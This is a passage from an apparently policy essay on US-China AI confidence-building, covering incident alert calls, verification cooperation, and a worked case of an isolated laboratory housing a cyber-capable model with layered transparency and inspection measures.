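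If Washington calls before China has noticed the intrusion, China has some reason to think it was an accident, because a government running a secret operation would rarely reveal it. If governments make such calls after 80% of accidental intrusions and 5% of deliberate ones, the chance that this one was deliberate falls from 50% to about 6%. An early call with details China can check against its own records could stop a dangerous misunderstanding, even between governments that do not trust each other.

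Promises about the future are harder to back up in this way. Bessent can tell Beijing that Washington has no plans to use a model against China, but he would probably say so even if it did. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, accordingly list mistrust among the main obstacles.

Talks can at least prepare for verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recall that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection methods during the Cold War. Chinese and American engineers could test power meters and seals together long before their governments agreed on what to measure. The two governments plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence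 Incidents*. This may be slow work. Earlier in the year, even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are in the same city, only came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

### A worked case: the isolated facility

Suppose an American laboratory has a model that can break into well-run networks. To protect it from thieves, the laboratory moves it into a new building with no outside network connection. Staff carry questions in and answers out on drives that a guard inspects. An analyst in Beijing sees that the laboratory has moved a dangerous model out of view and assumes it is meant for attacks.

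**Isolation.** The move itself should reassure the analyst a little. On Zero Energy, the models exchanged data with their target for hours, and a model with no connection cannot do that. But it can still study a copy of some Chinese software, find a flaw and write an attack program for somebody else to launch. *Remaining fear: attack programs that leave on a drive.*

**A rule on use.** The laboratory announces that the model will work only on repairs and that no attack program may leave the building. The guard now has something definite to look for. But the government could order an exception tomorrow, and nobody outside would know. *Remaining fear: a rule that the holder can drop without warning.*

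**Shared repairs.** The laboratory promises to report every flaw to the software's maker, Chinese makers included, and to do so promptly. Beijing can test this roughly. If its own researchers find 100 flaws in a program and the laboratory had already reported 80 of them, the laboratory is probably not keeping much back. If it had reported only ten, it may be hoarding flaws, or its model may simply miss what the Chinese researchers find. *Remaining fear: the few flaws most worth keeping.*

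**Visible facts.** The laboratory publishes the building's address, the number of chips and the power supply, say 5 megawatts. Satellites might have missed a site that small, so the analyst learns something. If the supply later grows to 50 megawatts, Beijing will know that the building has a new purpose. But searching for flaws takes too little computing to stand out on a meter. *Remaining fear: hostile work on a small scale, or a more powerful model in training somewhere else.*

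**Verification.** FlexHEG chips do not exist yet, so the laboratory invites inspectors from a country that both sides accept. They count the chips, seal the racks, read the meter and confirm that no cable leaves the building, all without going near the weights. This is easier than checking a connected site, where they would have to judge what every connection carried. But a two-terabyte model fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. *Remaining fear: a second copy in another building.*

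**Notice.** Before construction starts, American officials tell Beijing what the building is for and whom to call if something goes wrong. Notice has a risk of its own, since a rival that expects to lose its chance of sabotage may act early. The officials can reduce that risk by offering the inspections in the same conversation, so that Beijing expects to see more of the project as it loses the ability to damage it. If a Chinese network is then attacked in the week of the move, Beijing has someone to ask before it draws conclusions. *Remaining fear: that the NSA has its own copy, which none of these measures covers.*
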